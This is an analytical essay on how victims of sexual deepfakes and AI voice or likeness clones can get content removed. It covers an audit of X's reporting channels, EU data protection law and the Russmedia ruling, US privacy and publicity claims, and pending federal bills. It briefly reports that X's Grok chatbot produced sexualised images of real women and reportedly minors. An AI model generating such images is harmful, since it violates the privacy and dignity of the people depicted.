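The week between the two rounds of reports is the least troubling. Li and colleagues call it negligible because they timed each removal from its own report, but X could still have changed its staffing or rules in between. The overlap between the two periods is a better reason to discount the gap. The nudity reports were still pending when X acted on the copyright notices, and they stayed pending afterwards. One of the invented women, "Jessica W.", reported five copies of her picture as nudity and got no response. A week later X accepted that she owned the picture and deleted five other copies, while the first five stayed up.

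The hashtags are a more serious problem. X allows consensual pornography, so a moderator handling a nudity report has to decide whether the person shown agreed to the post. The moderator here would have seen an AI-made nude tagged as porn on a bare new account, which looks much like X's other adult spam. Under X's 2021 policy, anyone could report a picture posted with certain signs of abuse, such as the person's contact details or a message wishing her harm. The test posts had none of these signs. A harasser who posts a nude with his ex-girlfriend's name and phone number gives moderators far more evidence of abuse. The hashtags are irrelevant to a copyright notice, because they don't affect whether the image is a copy.

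The posts also had a median of only seven views. If X ranks nudity reports by views, these would have been near the bottom. But wide reach did not help the two boys in *Doe*.

The copyright form asked for a street address, a link to the original photo, a legal acknowledgement and a signature, while the nudity form asked for official ID. The biggest gap in the paper is that Li and colleagues print the wording of both reports in an appendix but don't explain what, if anything, they supplied as ID for a woman who did not exist. If they left the field empty, or uploaded something that X could recognise as false, X had a reason unrelated to the law to disregard all 25 nudity reports.

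Even so, when the short copyright message was incomplete, X wrote back and asked for what was missing, but it made no such request of the women who reported nudity. A missing ID could explain why X did not remove the pictures, but it is a poor excuse for never telling someone who reports a nude of herself that she needs to provide one. If the missing ID was the cause, the experiment measured how X treats incomplete reports, and a woman with a passport might have had a removal rate above 0%.

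### What X was checking

Both sets of reports were false. The team had made the images by typing prompts into a generator, so nobody could truthfully write "This is a photo of me". Nobody could truthfully claim to own the copyright either, at least on the Copyright Office's view that a picture needs a human author. The supposed owners were invented and had random US addresses. A platform that verified every claim perfectly would have rejected all 50 reports.

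X therefore can't have been checking ownership in any depth. It could check that the form was complete, and the failed short message shows that it did. It could also follow the link to the "original" and see that the two pictures matched, but the link proves only that the picture also exists somewhere else. An abuser could supply such a link as easily as the woman in the picture could.

The 100% figure is therefore the success rate of well-formed notices, whether or not they are valid. That helps a woman who does not own the copyright in images of her, but it also helps anyone who wants to remove someone else's lawful picture. When UMSI asked Li about the new federal duty to remove intimate images, she warned of "collateral damage" from rules that force fast removals. The copyright half of her experiment shows how little a platform may check when it acts quickly.

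Li thinks legal pressure explains why X acted on the false copyright reports but not on the false nudity reports. Mary Anne Franks, president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a US group that campaigns against intimate image abuse, made the same point more bitterly in Iyer (2024), *New Research Highlights X's Failures in Removing Non-Consensual Intimate Media*. She argued that women's privacy rights count only if they "can be framed as property rights". Franks is not neutral, because her organisation's head of research co-authored the paper, but she had expected the result and the experiment fits her view.

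Alternatively, consent may be harder to judge than copying, in which case X might have neglected nudity reports even if a law had backed them.

X's total silence on the nudity reports counts against this explanation. If moderators had been struggling with hard questions about consent, some of the 25 reports should have produced a refusal, a request for more evidence or an inconsistent result. The silence suggests that nobody was trying to answer those questions, and companies tend to staff the queues that can get them sued. But the experiment can't settle the matter, because the copyright and nudity forms differed in both their legal force and the question they put to the reviewer. Separating those effects would take a third group of reports, about consent and with a legal deadline. X has had such a form since the Take It Down Act's removal duty took effect, and promises on its page *US Take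 It Down Act* to act on valid reports within 48 hours. If X now removes the pictures reported there, that would strongly support Li's explanation.

### Later tests and other platforms

Nobody appears to have run that test or repeated the original one, on X or anywhere else. The closest follow-up, Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, checked whether the new forms exist. It looked for reporting options on 16 services in May 2026 and found one everywhere except at Apple, but its reporters did not submit pictures to see what happened. The Applied Social Media Lab (2026), at Harvard, studied the forms and policies of seven platforms but not their removal rates.

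Other organisations have measured how X responds to reports of different material, and their figures suggest it is not uniformly negligent. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025), a German test of reports made under the EU's Digital Services Act, found high removal rates at X and the lowest at YouTube. According to INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), X removed 52.6% of what organisations with "trusted partner" status flagged through a special channel, while Instagram removed 17.4%. Both exercises seem to have dealt mainly with hate speech, so their figures can't be compared with the 0%. Still, they make it less likely that X ignored every user report, and more likely that the failure lay in the nudity channel or in how the team used it.

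There is less evidence about reports of nudity itself. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* describes reporting a post that advertised a nudification tool. X did reply, but said the post broke no rule. This was only one post, and an advertisement is not a nude image of anyone. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people who had reported real intimate images of themselves. The interviewees described inconsistent responses and little action across platforms. Their accounts don't provide a removal rate, but they weaken the suspicion that the nudity reports on X failed only because the women in the images were invented.

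The copyright result does not generalize well to other sites. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by much the same Michigan team, examined over 54,000 copyright reports about intimate images, covering more than a decade. Google quickly delisted more than half of the addresses in the non-commercial requests, whereas X removed all 25 images reported for copyright, and the researchers judged the DMCA ineffective for this purpose overall. Some sites don't respond at all. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one deepfake site, with hosting records that point to Belize, that honours neither copyright notices nor requests under the Take It Down Act and has no removal procedure. Such sites have less to fear from a notice than X, a large company with offices, assets and a registered agent in the United States.

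### The ethics of the test and the problem of repeating it

The university's review board classed the study as "not regulated" because it involved no human subjects. Li and colleagues took precautions anyway. They chose X over Reddit partly because Reddit's volunteer moderators would have had to look at the pictures, and they did not promote the posts. But they did put 50 fake nudes on a public site, made with models that may have been trained on images of people who never consented. The posts got about eight views each, so they can't have done much harm, and the study didn't require any victim to relive their abuse.

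Their defence of the false copyright notices is less convincing. They argue that audits sometimes have to break platform rules, and cite a court case in which researchers won the right to test for discrimination with fake profiles. That covers X's terms of service, but the notices also include a statement under penalty of perjury, which is a matter of federal law. The burden on X was small, since it receives more than 150,000 copyright notices a year and the team sent 25.

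A change in X's rules has made the test harder to repeat. X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2026), rewritten in August, explicitly names AI-made images and lets anyone report them. It also says X "may" suspend the original poster, where X previously promised that it would. The policy now protects only "an identifiable real adult", so a nude of an invented woman would break no rule, and X could leave it up after a report. Using faces that belonged to nobody made the 2024 study defensible, but a new study that did the same would not show whether X enforces its policy.

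A volunteer could use her real face and ID, but a fake nude of her would then stay on X for as long as the company ignored the report, and her claim that she never consented would be false. Researchers could instead ask people who are already reporting real images to record which form they used and when the picture disappeared. That would avoid the deception and the extra nudes, but victims choose a claim to suit their case. Those who can use copyright took the picture themselves, so the comparison would no longer be between identical images.

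## Privacy complaints, data protection law and civil suits

A woman who did not take the photograph, and so has no copyright to assert, will usually complain that the fake invades her privacy. She may rely on a company's own rules, European data protection law or the privacy law of an American state, depending on where she complains. Google and YouTube wrote their own rules and can change them at will. Data protection law is mandatory, and regulators can fine companies that break it. An American privacy suit usually binds only the person who posted the image.

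### Google's and YouTube's own rules

Google delists sexual deepfakes at the request of the person shown or her representative. According to Google, she must be identifiable, the content must falsely show her nude or in a sexually explicit situation, and someone must have distributed it without her consent. She doesn't have to own the photograph, swear to anything or prove harm.

For a picture in Google's image search, she signs in to a Google account, opens the picture, selects "Remove result" from the menu and answers that it is a sexual image of her. She can specify whether the image is real or AI-made. For anything else, she fills out a form with the address of each page and attaches screenshots, which she may edit to show only her face. Google reviews only the addresses she lists. In its 2024 instructions, Google promised to explain any refusal briefly and allowed her to resubmit the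 request with more evidence.

Google may keep a newsworthy page in its results. It can also grant a partial removal, which hides the page only from searches that contain her name. That helps if an employer looks her up, but not if someone is browsing for deepfakes.

A DMCA notice covers only the copies she lists, whereas Google says it also tries to find and remove duplicates of a sexual image. In *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search*, Google added that after a successful request it would try to filter explicit results from similar searches about the same person, and that it had changed its rankings to push explicit fakes down. It credited that year's changes with cutting exposure to explicit images by more than 70% on searches for fakes of named people. That figure measures what searchers saw, so she can't use it to estimate how likely Google is to grant her request or how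 long she will wait. Google's help page sets no deadline.

YouTube bans pornography, so its privacy complaint process matters less for sexual deepfakes than for cloned voices and impersonations. People can ask YouTube to remove realistic AI-made content that looks or sounds like them. YouTube first gives the uploader 48 hours to act, according to Engadget's *New YouTube policy lets you request the removal of AI-generated content*. The uploader can trim or blur the video, or close the complaint by deleting it. If the problem remains, YouTube reviews the video, considering factors such as whether viewers can easily identify the person, whether the uploader disclosed the use of AI, and whether the video is parody or satire. A video that clones a doctor's voice to sell pills should fail this review, but if the doctor uses only this process, the video can stay up for those 48 hours.

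YouTube also offers a tool called likeness detection, which looks for videos in which a user's face may have been altered or generated. When it finds one, the user can file a privacy request or a copyright request from the same menu.

None of this gives the woman a right she could enforce in court. X's nudity rule, which X ignored in the Michigan test, was also a promise that victims could not enforce in court.

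### Erasure under European data protection law

Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she can require a "controller" to erase personal data about her without undue delay. One ground is that the controller had no lawful basis for using the data. The controller must tell her within a month what it has done, though it can take two more months if the request is complex. It can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression or for a legal claim. If it made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that she wants their copies erased. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and she can sue for compensation.

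Data protection law can cover a sexual deepfake even though the body in it isn't the victim's, because personal data means information relating to an identifiable person, and that information can be false. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has held that claims about a person's sex life are specially protected "sensitive" data even when they are untrue, as the law professor Lorna Woods explains (Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*). Woods thinks non-consensual intimate images clearly belong in that category too. A controller normally needs explicit consent to publish such data, and the woman in a sexual deepfake has not given it, so she has little to prove beyond the fact that the picture depicts her.

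The harder question is who counts as the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. The stranger who posted the fake is a controller. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, which might cover a classmate who makes a fake and keeps it on his phone, but not someone who posts it publicly online. Even so, the stranger's status as a controller is little help to the victim if she can't find him.

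Search engines have been controllers since the CJEU ruled against Google in 2014. *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (Keller, 2026) reports that people have since asked Google to delist nearly 7 million pages, and that Google rejected 3.2 million of those requests as legally invalid. The requests concern all sorts of personal information, so the refusal rate of nearly half is a poor guide to the woman's chances. The CJEU decided in 2019 that EU law does not oblige Google to delist pages outside the EU. Google applies its voluntary rule on sexual images worldwide, so that rule may get the pages delisted in more countries, although Google is free to withdraw it.

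The legal position of social networks and other hosts was unclear until December 2025. EU law shields a host from liability for what its users post if it does not know that the material is illegal and removes it promptly once it does (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026, *When Hosting Becomes Doing*). This exemption began in the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 and is now part of the Digital Services Act (DSA). It resembles the American safe harbour for copyright but covers almost every kind of illegal content. A European host that ignored a well-founded privacy complaint therefore already risked liability from which Section 230 protects an American host.

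### The *Russmedia* judgment

On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian classified-ads site owned by Russmedia Digital. The ad falsely claimed that a woman was offering sexual services, and it included her phone number and photographs of her. Russmedia removed the ad within an hour of her request, but it had already appeared on other sites, where it stayed up. The photographs were apparently not intimate, and AI played no part. The harm is still close to that of a sexual deepfake, because someone used ordinary pictures of a woman to tell strangers something false about her sex life.

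She sued, and a court in Cluj-Napoca ordered Russmedia to pay her €7,000. A second court reversed that decision because Russmedia was only a host. A third court asked the CJEU for guidance. The CJEU ruled on 2 December 2025, and its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), sets out the main points of the ruling.

The judges held that Russmedia was a controller of the data in the ad, even though a user had written it. Under its terms of use, Russmedia could copy, modify and distribute users' ads and pass them to partners, so it was not publishing them purely on the users' behalf. It also organised how the ads appeared and let people post them anonymously. As Woods notes, the judges seem to have listed these factors as alternatives, and many other services have similar terms.

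As a controller, the operator of such a marketplace must take several steps before it publishes an ad:

1. It must identify ads that contain sensitive data.
2. It must check whether the advertiser is the person the data describe.
3. If not, it must refuse the ad unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception in the GDPR applies.

It must also take technical measures to stop other sites from copying the sensitive ads it publishes. Woods reads this as a duty to try, which would not make the site automatically liable whenever someone copies an ad.

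Finally, Russmedia could not use the hosting exemption to escape these duties. It removed the ad within an hour, which would have been a good defence to most other claims, but this did not settle whether its conduct before publication was lawful. The CJEU interprets the law but does not decide the dispute, so the case went back to the Romanian court.

### How far the ruling reaches

If social networks have the same duties, the woman in the fake nude could argue that the network should never have published it. Hamburg's data protection regulator took a middle position in May in *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (Hamburgische Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, 2026). It concluded that the judgment can apply to social networks that spread personal content for their own commercial ends, for example by ranking it with algorithms, and that Facebook, Instagram and YouTube may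 meet that test.

The regulator does not think networks must check every private user's post in advance, because that would burden free expression too heavily. It would expect checks on commercial accounts. In its view, once someone complains about a fake from an anonymous private account, the network must remove the reported image and take reasonable measures against recognisably identical copies, which German lawyers call "notice and sweep". Hash matching could find the same file again, but it is unsettled whether a new fake of the same woman counts as the same content. The regulator also notes that the CJEU derived these duties from a controller's general responsibilities, and did not hold that Article 17 lets a victim demand that future posts stay offline.

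*EuGH stärkt Betroffene digitaler Gewalt auf Online-Plattformen* (2025), by the Deutscher Juristinnenbund, an association of German women lawyers, welcomed the ruling as a help to victims of digital violence. The more careful criticism of the ruling is that it undercut the hosting exemption. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) says platforms can no longer rely on the exemption with confidence when a case involves data protection. Techdirt's *EU’s Top Court Just Made It Literally Impossible* (2025) went further, arguing that nobody could now lawfully run a site with user-generated content in the EU. That is an exaggeration, at least so far, since such sites are still running a year later.

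Keller, who teaches platform regulation at Stanford and was a lawyer for Google in 2014, makes the fullest case against the ruling. EU law forbids governments to make hosts carry out "general monitoring", yet a site can hardly find sensitive ads before publication without checking every ad. The judges said this was not general monitoring but did not explain why. Identity checks would end anonymous posting for some users and could turn a classified-ads site into a register of sex workers. Large platforms already have filters they can adapt, while small competitors may not survive the cost. Russmedia, a small company, did not file a brief with the CJEU.

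Keller also expects platforms to change how they treat the person who posted the material. Under the DSA, a host must tell him about the removal and let him appeal. But data protection authorities and courts have generally forbidden search engines to send such notices when they delist pages under the GDPR. Keller sees the lack of notice as a loss for free expression, and it would be one for a wrongly accused journalist. For a woman hiding from an abusive ex, though, it is an advantage over copyright law, under which he may receive her takedown notice with her address on it.

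I find Keller's objection to checks before publication stronger than her objection to duties after a complaint. A network can search for copies of a reported nude without screening everyone's posts, and the woman has already done the work of finding the first copy. The Hamburg regulator's reading keeps most of that benefit, but it does not bind courts, and cautious platforms may follow the broader reading anyway.

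The CJEU has since narrowed the hosting exemption in cases that do not depend on data protection. In June 2026 it held that a service can lose the exemption if it uses algorithms to determine which user information to broadcast, because it then controls that information. In July it denied Google the exemption for YouTube channels whose content Google examines before sharing revenue with them. Baneke and colleagues see a conflict with the DSA, which requires the largest platforms to actively manage risks, while the exemption favours those that stay neutral. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, has warned of collateral damage to free expression (Schmon (2026), in *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability*).

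The next test is the case of Renate Künast, a German Green politician who wants Facebook to remove a false quotation she reported and its copies. Courts in Frankfurt accepted such a duty in 2022 and 2024. Germany's highest civil court paused the case to wait for *Russmedia*, and in October 2026 the dispute moved to the CJEU (Nicolaus 2026, *Künast-Klage gegen Meta*; Brenneke 2026, *Löschung von Falschzitaten*). The answer will matter to anyone who has reported one copy of a fake and does not want to search for the rest.

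### The inquiries into X and Grok

A person whose erasure request fails can complain to a data protection regulator for free. X's main data protection regulator in the EU is Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because X's European company is in Dublin. The Irish regulator had a strong case to examine in the Grok images because X's own chatbot had produced them. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026), the images showed women, including politicians, and reportedly minors.

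The Irish regulator opened a formal inquiry in February 2026, and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation into X and xAI the same month. Neither appears to have published a decision, so after more than nine months the people in the pictures still have no finding that anyone broke data protection law. Some of them also sued xAI separately.

Regulators can move faster when they ask a company to stop doing something. In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to the High Court in Dublin over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed within days to suspend it. In November 2026 X confirmed that it had also paused training AI on information its agent Grok Bot had gathered about third parties, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). Both pauses concerned training data and did not remove any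 sexual images.

Much of the AI work of Ireland's Data Protection Commission is advising companies on their products. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, a period that ended just as the Grok images began to spread. Such supervision might stop the next image generator from undressing people, but a woman whose picture is already online needs someone to act on it.

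### Suing the person who posted it

Most American states recognise some or all of four privacy wrongs: intruding on someone's private affairs, publicising private facts, placing someone in a false light, and using someone's name or likeness for gain. The last is closely related to the right of publicity. The other three were not made for deepfakes. A stranger who makes a fake nude from a public selfie has not intruded on anything, and the image reveals no private fact because the naked body is invented. False light fits best, since the image creates a false and highly offensive impression of the person shown. But some states reject that claim, and a poster who labels the image as AI-made can argue that it misled nobody.

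Section 230 bars these claims against the platform for hosting the picture, so she has to sue the poster. If he is anonymous, she must usually file against an unnamed defendant and ask the court for subpoenas to the platform and perhaps to his internet provider. Even if she identifies him, he may live abroad or have no money.

Since October 2022, section 6851 of title 15 of the U.S. Code has also given people a federal claim against anyone who disclosed an intimate image of them, knowing that they had not consented or recklessly ignoring that possibility. The plaintiff can recover either actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs, and can ask the judge to order the defendant to stop showing the image. The OnlyFans performer's suit against X failed under this statute.

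It is unclear whether the section covers sexual deepfakes. Congress gave the claim to people whose body appears in the image "in whole or in part" and whom viewers can identify by their face, likeness or another feature. The woman could argue that her face is part of her body and appears in the fake. The poster would answer that Congress meant to protect people from having their own nudity exposed, and that the fake shows no real person's nudity. Her argument is stronger for a nudified selfie, which keeps much of the real photograph, than for a picture generated from a written description. No federal appeals court appears to have settled the question.

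The DEFIANCE Act would settle it in her favour. The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks where members of Congress stand, describes it as an expansion of the 2022 right to sue over real images. She could sue people who knowingly made a sexually explicit deepfake of her, shared it, asked for and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The existing claim requires a disclosure, so it doesn't cover someone who commissions a fake for himself. Labelling the image as fake would be no defence. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 in cases linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and she would have ten years to sue.

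The House has not voted on the bill. Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). The campaign group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House does not act before Congress adjourns. Even if the bill passes and the woman can sue the people who made and spread the fake, Section 230 will probably still protect platforms that merely host it.

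### What a judgment does to the copies

A judgment binds the defendant, but the copies may be on servers he does not control. Although *Hassell v. Bird* concerned Yelp reviews, its logic applies equally to images. A San Francisco lawyer, Dawn Hassell, sued a former client over reviews she considered defamatory. The client never responded, and a judge awarded Hassell more than $500,000 and ordered the reviews removed. The order also covered Yelp, which Hassell had not sued. In 2018 the California Supreme Court voted four to three to throw out the part directed at Yelp. Three of the judges in the majority relied on Section 230, and the fourth thought it unfair to bind a company that had not been heard in court.

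Hassell therefore had a judgment that the reviews were unlawful, but Yelp could leave them up. Many companies comply with such judgments voluntarily. A woman who wins against the man who posted a fake of her can send the judgment to Google and each host. It should carry more weight than her word alone, but it does not oblige them to act.

Twenty-two women won a more effective remedy in San Diego when they sued the operators of GirlsDoPorn, a website that had tricked them into making pornographic videos by promising that nobody would post them online. In January 2020 the judge awarded them nearly $13 million and ownership rights in the videos. Copies remained on other sites, and the ownership rights were the most useful part of the award for getting them removed, because platforms already obeyed removal demands from owners.

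The same remedy would do less for someone depicted in a deepfake. A judge could order the abuser to hand over any rights in the image, but the abuser may have none if AI generated it.

### How long each route takes

The documented cases involve different kinds of material, and the times below run either to removal or to a ruling. The two results from X are included for comparison.

| Route | Documented case | Time |
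|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice | X removes 25 AI-made nudes | 20.3 hours on average |
| Platform's own rule | X receives 25 reports of nudity | No removal within 21 days |
| Platform's own rule | YouTube receives a privacy complaint about an AI likeness | Up to 48 hours for the uploader to act, then a review |
| Direct complaint to a host | Russmedia removes the false ad | Within an hour |
| Suit under the GDPR | From the false ad to the CJEU's ruling on *Russmedia* | 7 years and 4 months |
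| Suit to remove copies | From Künast's first judgment to the CJEU | 4 years and 6 months, still open |
| Regulator's inquiry | Irish inquiry into Grok's sexualised images | More than 9 months, no decision found |
| US suit against a poster | *Hassell v. Bird*, filed in 2013 | About 5 years, and Yelp could keep the reviews |
| US suit against a website | GirlsDoPorn, filed in 2016 | About 3½ years |

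The fastest entry and one of the slowest come from the same case. Russmedia removed the ad within an hour, and the woman then spent more than seven years trying to establish whether it owed her anything more. A picture does not always stay up for as long as the lawsuit lasts. But if a host refuses to remove it, the victim has no quick way to force the host to act. The GDPR gives the host a month to answer, and a regulator or court may take far longer to deal with a refusal.

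Courts can issue urgent orders within days if the defendant is known and within reach, as the Irish regulator's application against X suggests. Questions of principle take much longer. The CJEU received the Romanian court's questions on 3 August 2023 and answered them 28 months later, according to the Danish text of its judgment, *Sag C-492/23, Russmedia Digital og Inform Media Press* (2025). If Künast's case takes as long, the court will decide in early 2029 whether a network must look for other copies of a picture once one has been reported.

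## Publicity and likeness claims

The doctor's case differs from that of the woman with the selfie because someone is using his cloned voice to sell pills on YouTube. In American law, the claim for this kind of commercial use is the right of publicity.

The right of publicity grew out of an early privacy case. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a flour company had printed on some 25,000 advertising posters without asking her. The next year the legislature passed a statute that New Yorkers still use, sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law. In 1953 a federal appeals court named the right and held that a player could sell it, in a dispute between chewing-gum companies over baseball players' photographs.

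What a plaintiff must prove varies by state. Under California common law, she must show that the defendant used her identity without consent, gained some advantage from it, "commercially or otherwise", and injured her. A separate California statute covers the knowing use of a name, voice or likeness on products or in advertising, and sets minimum damages of $750. New York requires a use "for advertising purposes or for the purposes of trade". Pennsylvania also requires that the name or likeness have commercial value, which its statute describes as something a person builds up with time, effort and money.

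Publicity and likeness claims suit a celebrity who has been faked in an advert. In October 2023 the actor Tom Hanks warned his followers about an AI version of himself promoting a dental plan. The advert was plainly commercial, and the fee he would have charged is a measure of his loss.

A pupil whose classmate posts a fake nude of her has a much weaker claim, although the harm to her is probably worse. She fails New York's test because the classmate is selling nothing, and Pennsylvania's because her face has no commercial value. California's "or otherwise" gives her a possible claim, but a court would struggle to put a price on the use. Her claim is stronger if a website charges for access to the fake or an app uses it as an advert, because somebody is then using her likeness commercially.

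Voices raise the same difficulty. When Bette Midler refused to sing for a car commercial, Ford's advertising agency hired a backing singer to imitate her. The Ninth Circuit let Midler sue in 1988, but its rule protects only distinctive and widely known voices. It would not help an unknown woman whose voice a scammer clones to ask her parents for money.

### Whether a face is intellectual property

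A celebrity with a good claim against the advertiser may have none against the platform that carries the advert. That depends on whether Section 230's exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property" covers the state right of publicity, and the federal appeals courts disagree on this point.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the publisher of a magazine of nude models sued a web host and a payment company whose clients had allegedly stolen its pictures. The models had signed their publicity rights over to the publisher. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers only federal intellectual property, so state publicity claims fell outside it. The judges reasoned that state laws differ widely, and a website reachable everywhere would otherwise have to satisfy the strictest of them.

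The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). A security camera in a New York shop had photographed Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, without her knowledge. The picture later appeared in adverts for dating services and erectile dysfunction treatments, including a dating advert on Facebook. The judges held, two to one, that Section 230 did not bar her claim against Facebook under Pennsylvania's statute. Congress had written "Federal" into the neighbouring exception for criminal law but not into the exception for intellectual property. The majority confined its ruling to Pennsylvania's right and did not decide whether every state's version falls under the exception.

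The Third Circuit reads the words of Section 230 more accurately, though the Ninth Circuit better explains what Congress was trying to achieve. *Hepp* is less risky for platforms than it may seem, because a plaintiff who gets past Section 230 must still prove that the platform broke the state's law.

An earlier case, *Doe v. Friendfinder* (2008), is closer to that of the woman with the selfie. Someone had created a false profile on an adult dating site, with a nude photograph and personal details that led a woman's acquaintances to think it was hers. The site then used parts of the profile in its advertising. A federal judge in New Hampshire dismissed her other privacy claims under Section 230 but let her publicity claim proceed because the company had used the profile to attract customers. A social network that merely hosts a fake nude has not done this.

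A publicity complaint puts pressure on a platform only in some places and over some kinds of content. In California, where many of the largest platforms have their headquarters, a company can ignore the complaint with little legal risk. In Pennsylvania, a complaint about an advert matters more, partly because the state's statute holds publishers of advertising liable only if they actually know the use is unauthorised, and a letter from the person shown gives them that knowledge.

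But getting a case heard in Pennsylvania is difficult. Hepp also sued Reddit and the image host Imgur, but both were dismissed from the case because Pennsylvania's courts had no jurisdiction over them. Meta's terms send most users' disputes to California. X's terms send them to Texas, where the Fifth Circuit appears not to have ruled on the question.

No statute sets a form for takedown requests based on publicity rights, a deadline for answering them or a safe harbour for platforms that comply, and nobody appears to have published a removal rate for them. A platform would probably read a letter from a film star's lawyer, but it has little reason to treat a pupil's message differently from any other report under its own rules.

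### State laws written for replicas

Tennessee passed the first state law aimed at AI voice clones in March 2024. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act took effect that July and added voices, including simulated ones, to the state's existing publicity statute. A person is liable for publishing someone's voice or likeness knowing that the individual has not authorised it, even if the publication is not an advert. The Act also covers anyone who supplies a tool whose primary purpose is to produce unauthorised likenesses. Record companies can enforce the rights of artists under contract to them.

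A Tennessee pupil thus no longer has to show that her classmate was selling something. But the legislature created only a right to sue, not a notice system for platforms, so she still has no procedure for getting the picture taken down. If she sues the platform, she faces the same split among courts over Section 230, and the Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee, does not seem to have taken a side.

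New York protects likeness through several separate provisions. Since 2021, people shown in sexually explicit deepfakes have been able to sue whoever spreads them, and labelling the image as fake is no defence. Another provision gives the heirs of dead performers some control over digital replicas. Since January 2025, certain contracts that let a company replace a performer's work with a replica have been unenforceable if they don't clearly describe the intended uses.

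The 1903 statute has also been useful against cloned voices. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage recorded scripts for clients they found on the freelance site Fiverr. They say the clients promised that the recordings were for research and testing radio adverts. Lovo, an AI company, then sold synthetic versions of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), a federal judge in Manhattan let their claims under sections 50 and 51 go ahead, along with claims for breach of contract and deceptive business practices.

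The judge rejected most of their federal claims. Copyright protects a recording but lets others imitate the sounds in it, so the clones' new speech did not infringe. Federal trademark law forbids false endorsements, and a celebrity can sometimes use it to avoid the split over Section 230, but these two voices did not work as brands as a famous voice can. The ruling only allows the case to continue, and it concerns a company that made and sold the clones itself, so it offers little help to someone whose cloned voice appears in a stranger's upload.

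### The NO FAKES Act

The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act would replace much of this patchwork with a federal right and a removal procedure. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Law360 covered the bill the same day in *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

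The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), in the version the committee sent to the full chamber, would give every individual a right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A replica is a newly created, highly realistic computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as that individual, in a work where the individual did not appear or whose character someone has materially altered. The right would not depend on fame or commercial use, so it would cover the pupil, the doctor and the woman with the selfie, no matter who took the original photograph.

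The person shown sends a notice to the platform's registered agent. She identifies herself and the material, says where it is, gives contact details, and states in good faith that the use is unauthorised and that none of the exceptions for speech applies. Only someone acting on her behalf has to swear, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorised to. The law firm Manatt notes in *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* that Congress modelled the new counter-notice on the DMCA, but the two systems differ in ways that mostly favour the complainant.

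| | DMCA notice | NO FAKES notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | The copyright owner or an agent | The person shown, a parent of a minor, an heir or licensee, or an agent |
| Speed of removal | "Expeditiously" | As soon as is technologically and practically feasible |
| Later uploads of the same file | The owner sends a new notice | Sites for user uploads must remove files that match a digital fingerprint |
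| After a counter-notice | The host must restore the item in 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues | The platform may restore it after at least 14 days unless the complainant sues |
| Knowingly false notice | Damages and legal costs | $25,000 or, if greater, damages and legal costs |
| Fixed damages against a platform | $750 to $150,000 per work, if registered in time | $25,000 per work, or up to $750,000 without a good-faith effort to comply |

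The duty to catch later uploads covers only files posted after the platform has processed the notice, so the woman must still report copies that were already there. The fingerprint must be precise enough to make a false match practically impossible and, like other hashes, would miss a new fake. Search engines and web hosts have no duty to catch later uploads. They can choose whether to register an agent and join the notice system, but an unregistered company can still be liable if it knows about an unauthorised replica and leaves it up.

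A platform that ignores notices would risk the larger penalty of $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work. A court that counted each view as a display would reach the cap after 150 views. Unlike a copyright owner seeking statutory damages, the woman would not have to register anything beforehand. The bill would also count as an intellectual property law under Section 230, which would settle the dispute between *CCBill* and *Hepp* for this new right.

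The bill still leaves gaps for victims. It sets no number of hours for removal, whereas the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48. A fake passed around a small private chat may fall outside a right that covers making replicas available to the public. Someone who makes a replica of an unknown person can also escape liability by showing that the resemblance was purely coincidental, though an abuser who attaches the victim's name to the picture could hardly use this defence. It is not available if the person is famous and their likeness has commercial value.

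#### Satire, news and the incentive to delete

The exceptions cover news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, satire, parody and fleeting uses. None applies to replicas showing sexually explicit conduct. That term comes from federal criminal law and covers sex acts and the lascivious display of genitals, but not all nudity. The poster of a topless fake could therefore still try to argue that it was satire. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), drafted by Senators Coons and Blackburn, would also exclude likenesses that players create inside video games from the system for user uploads.

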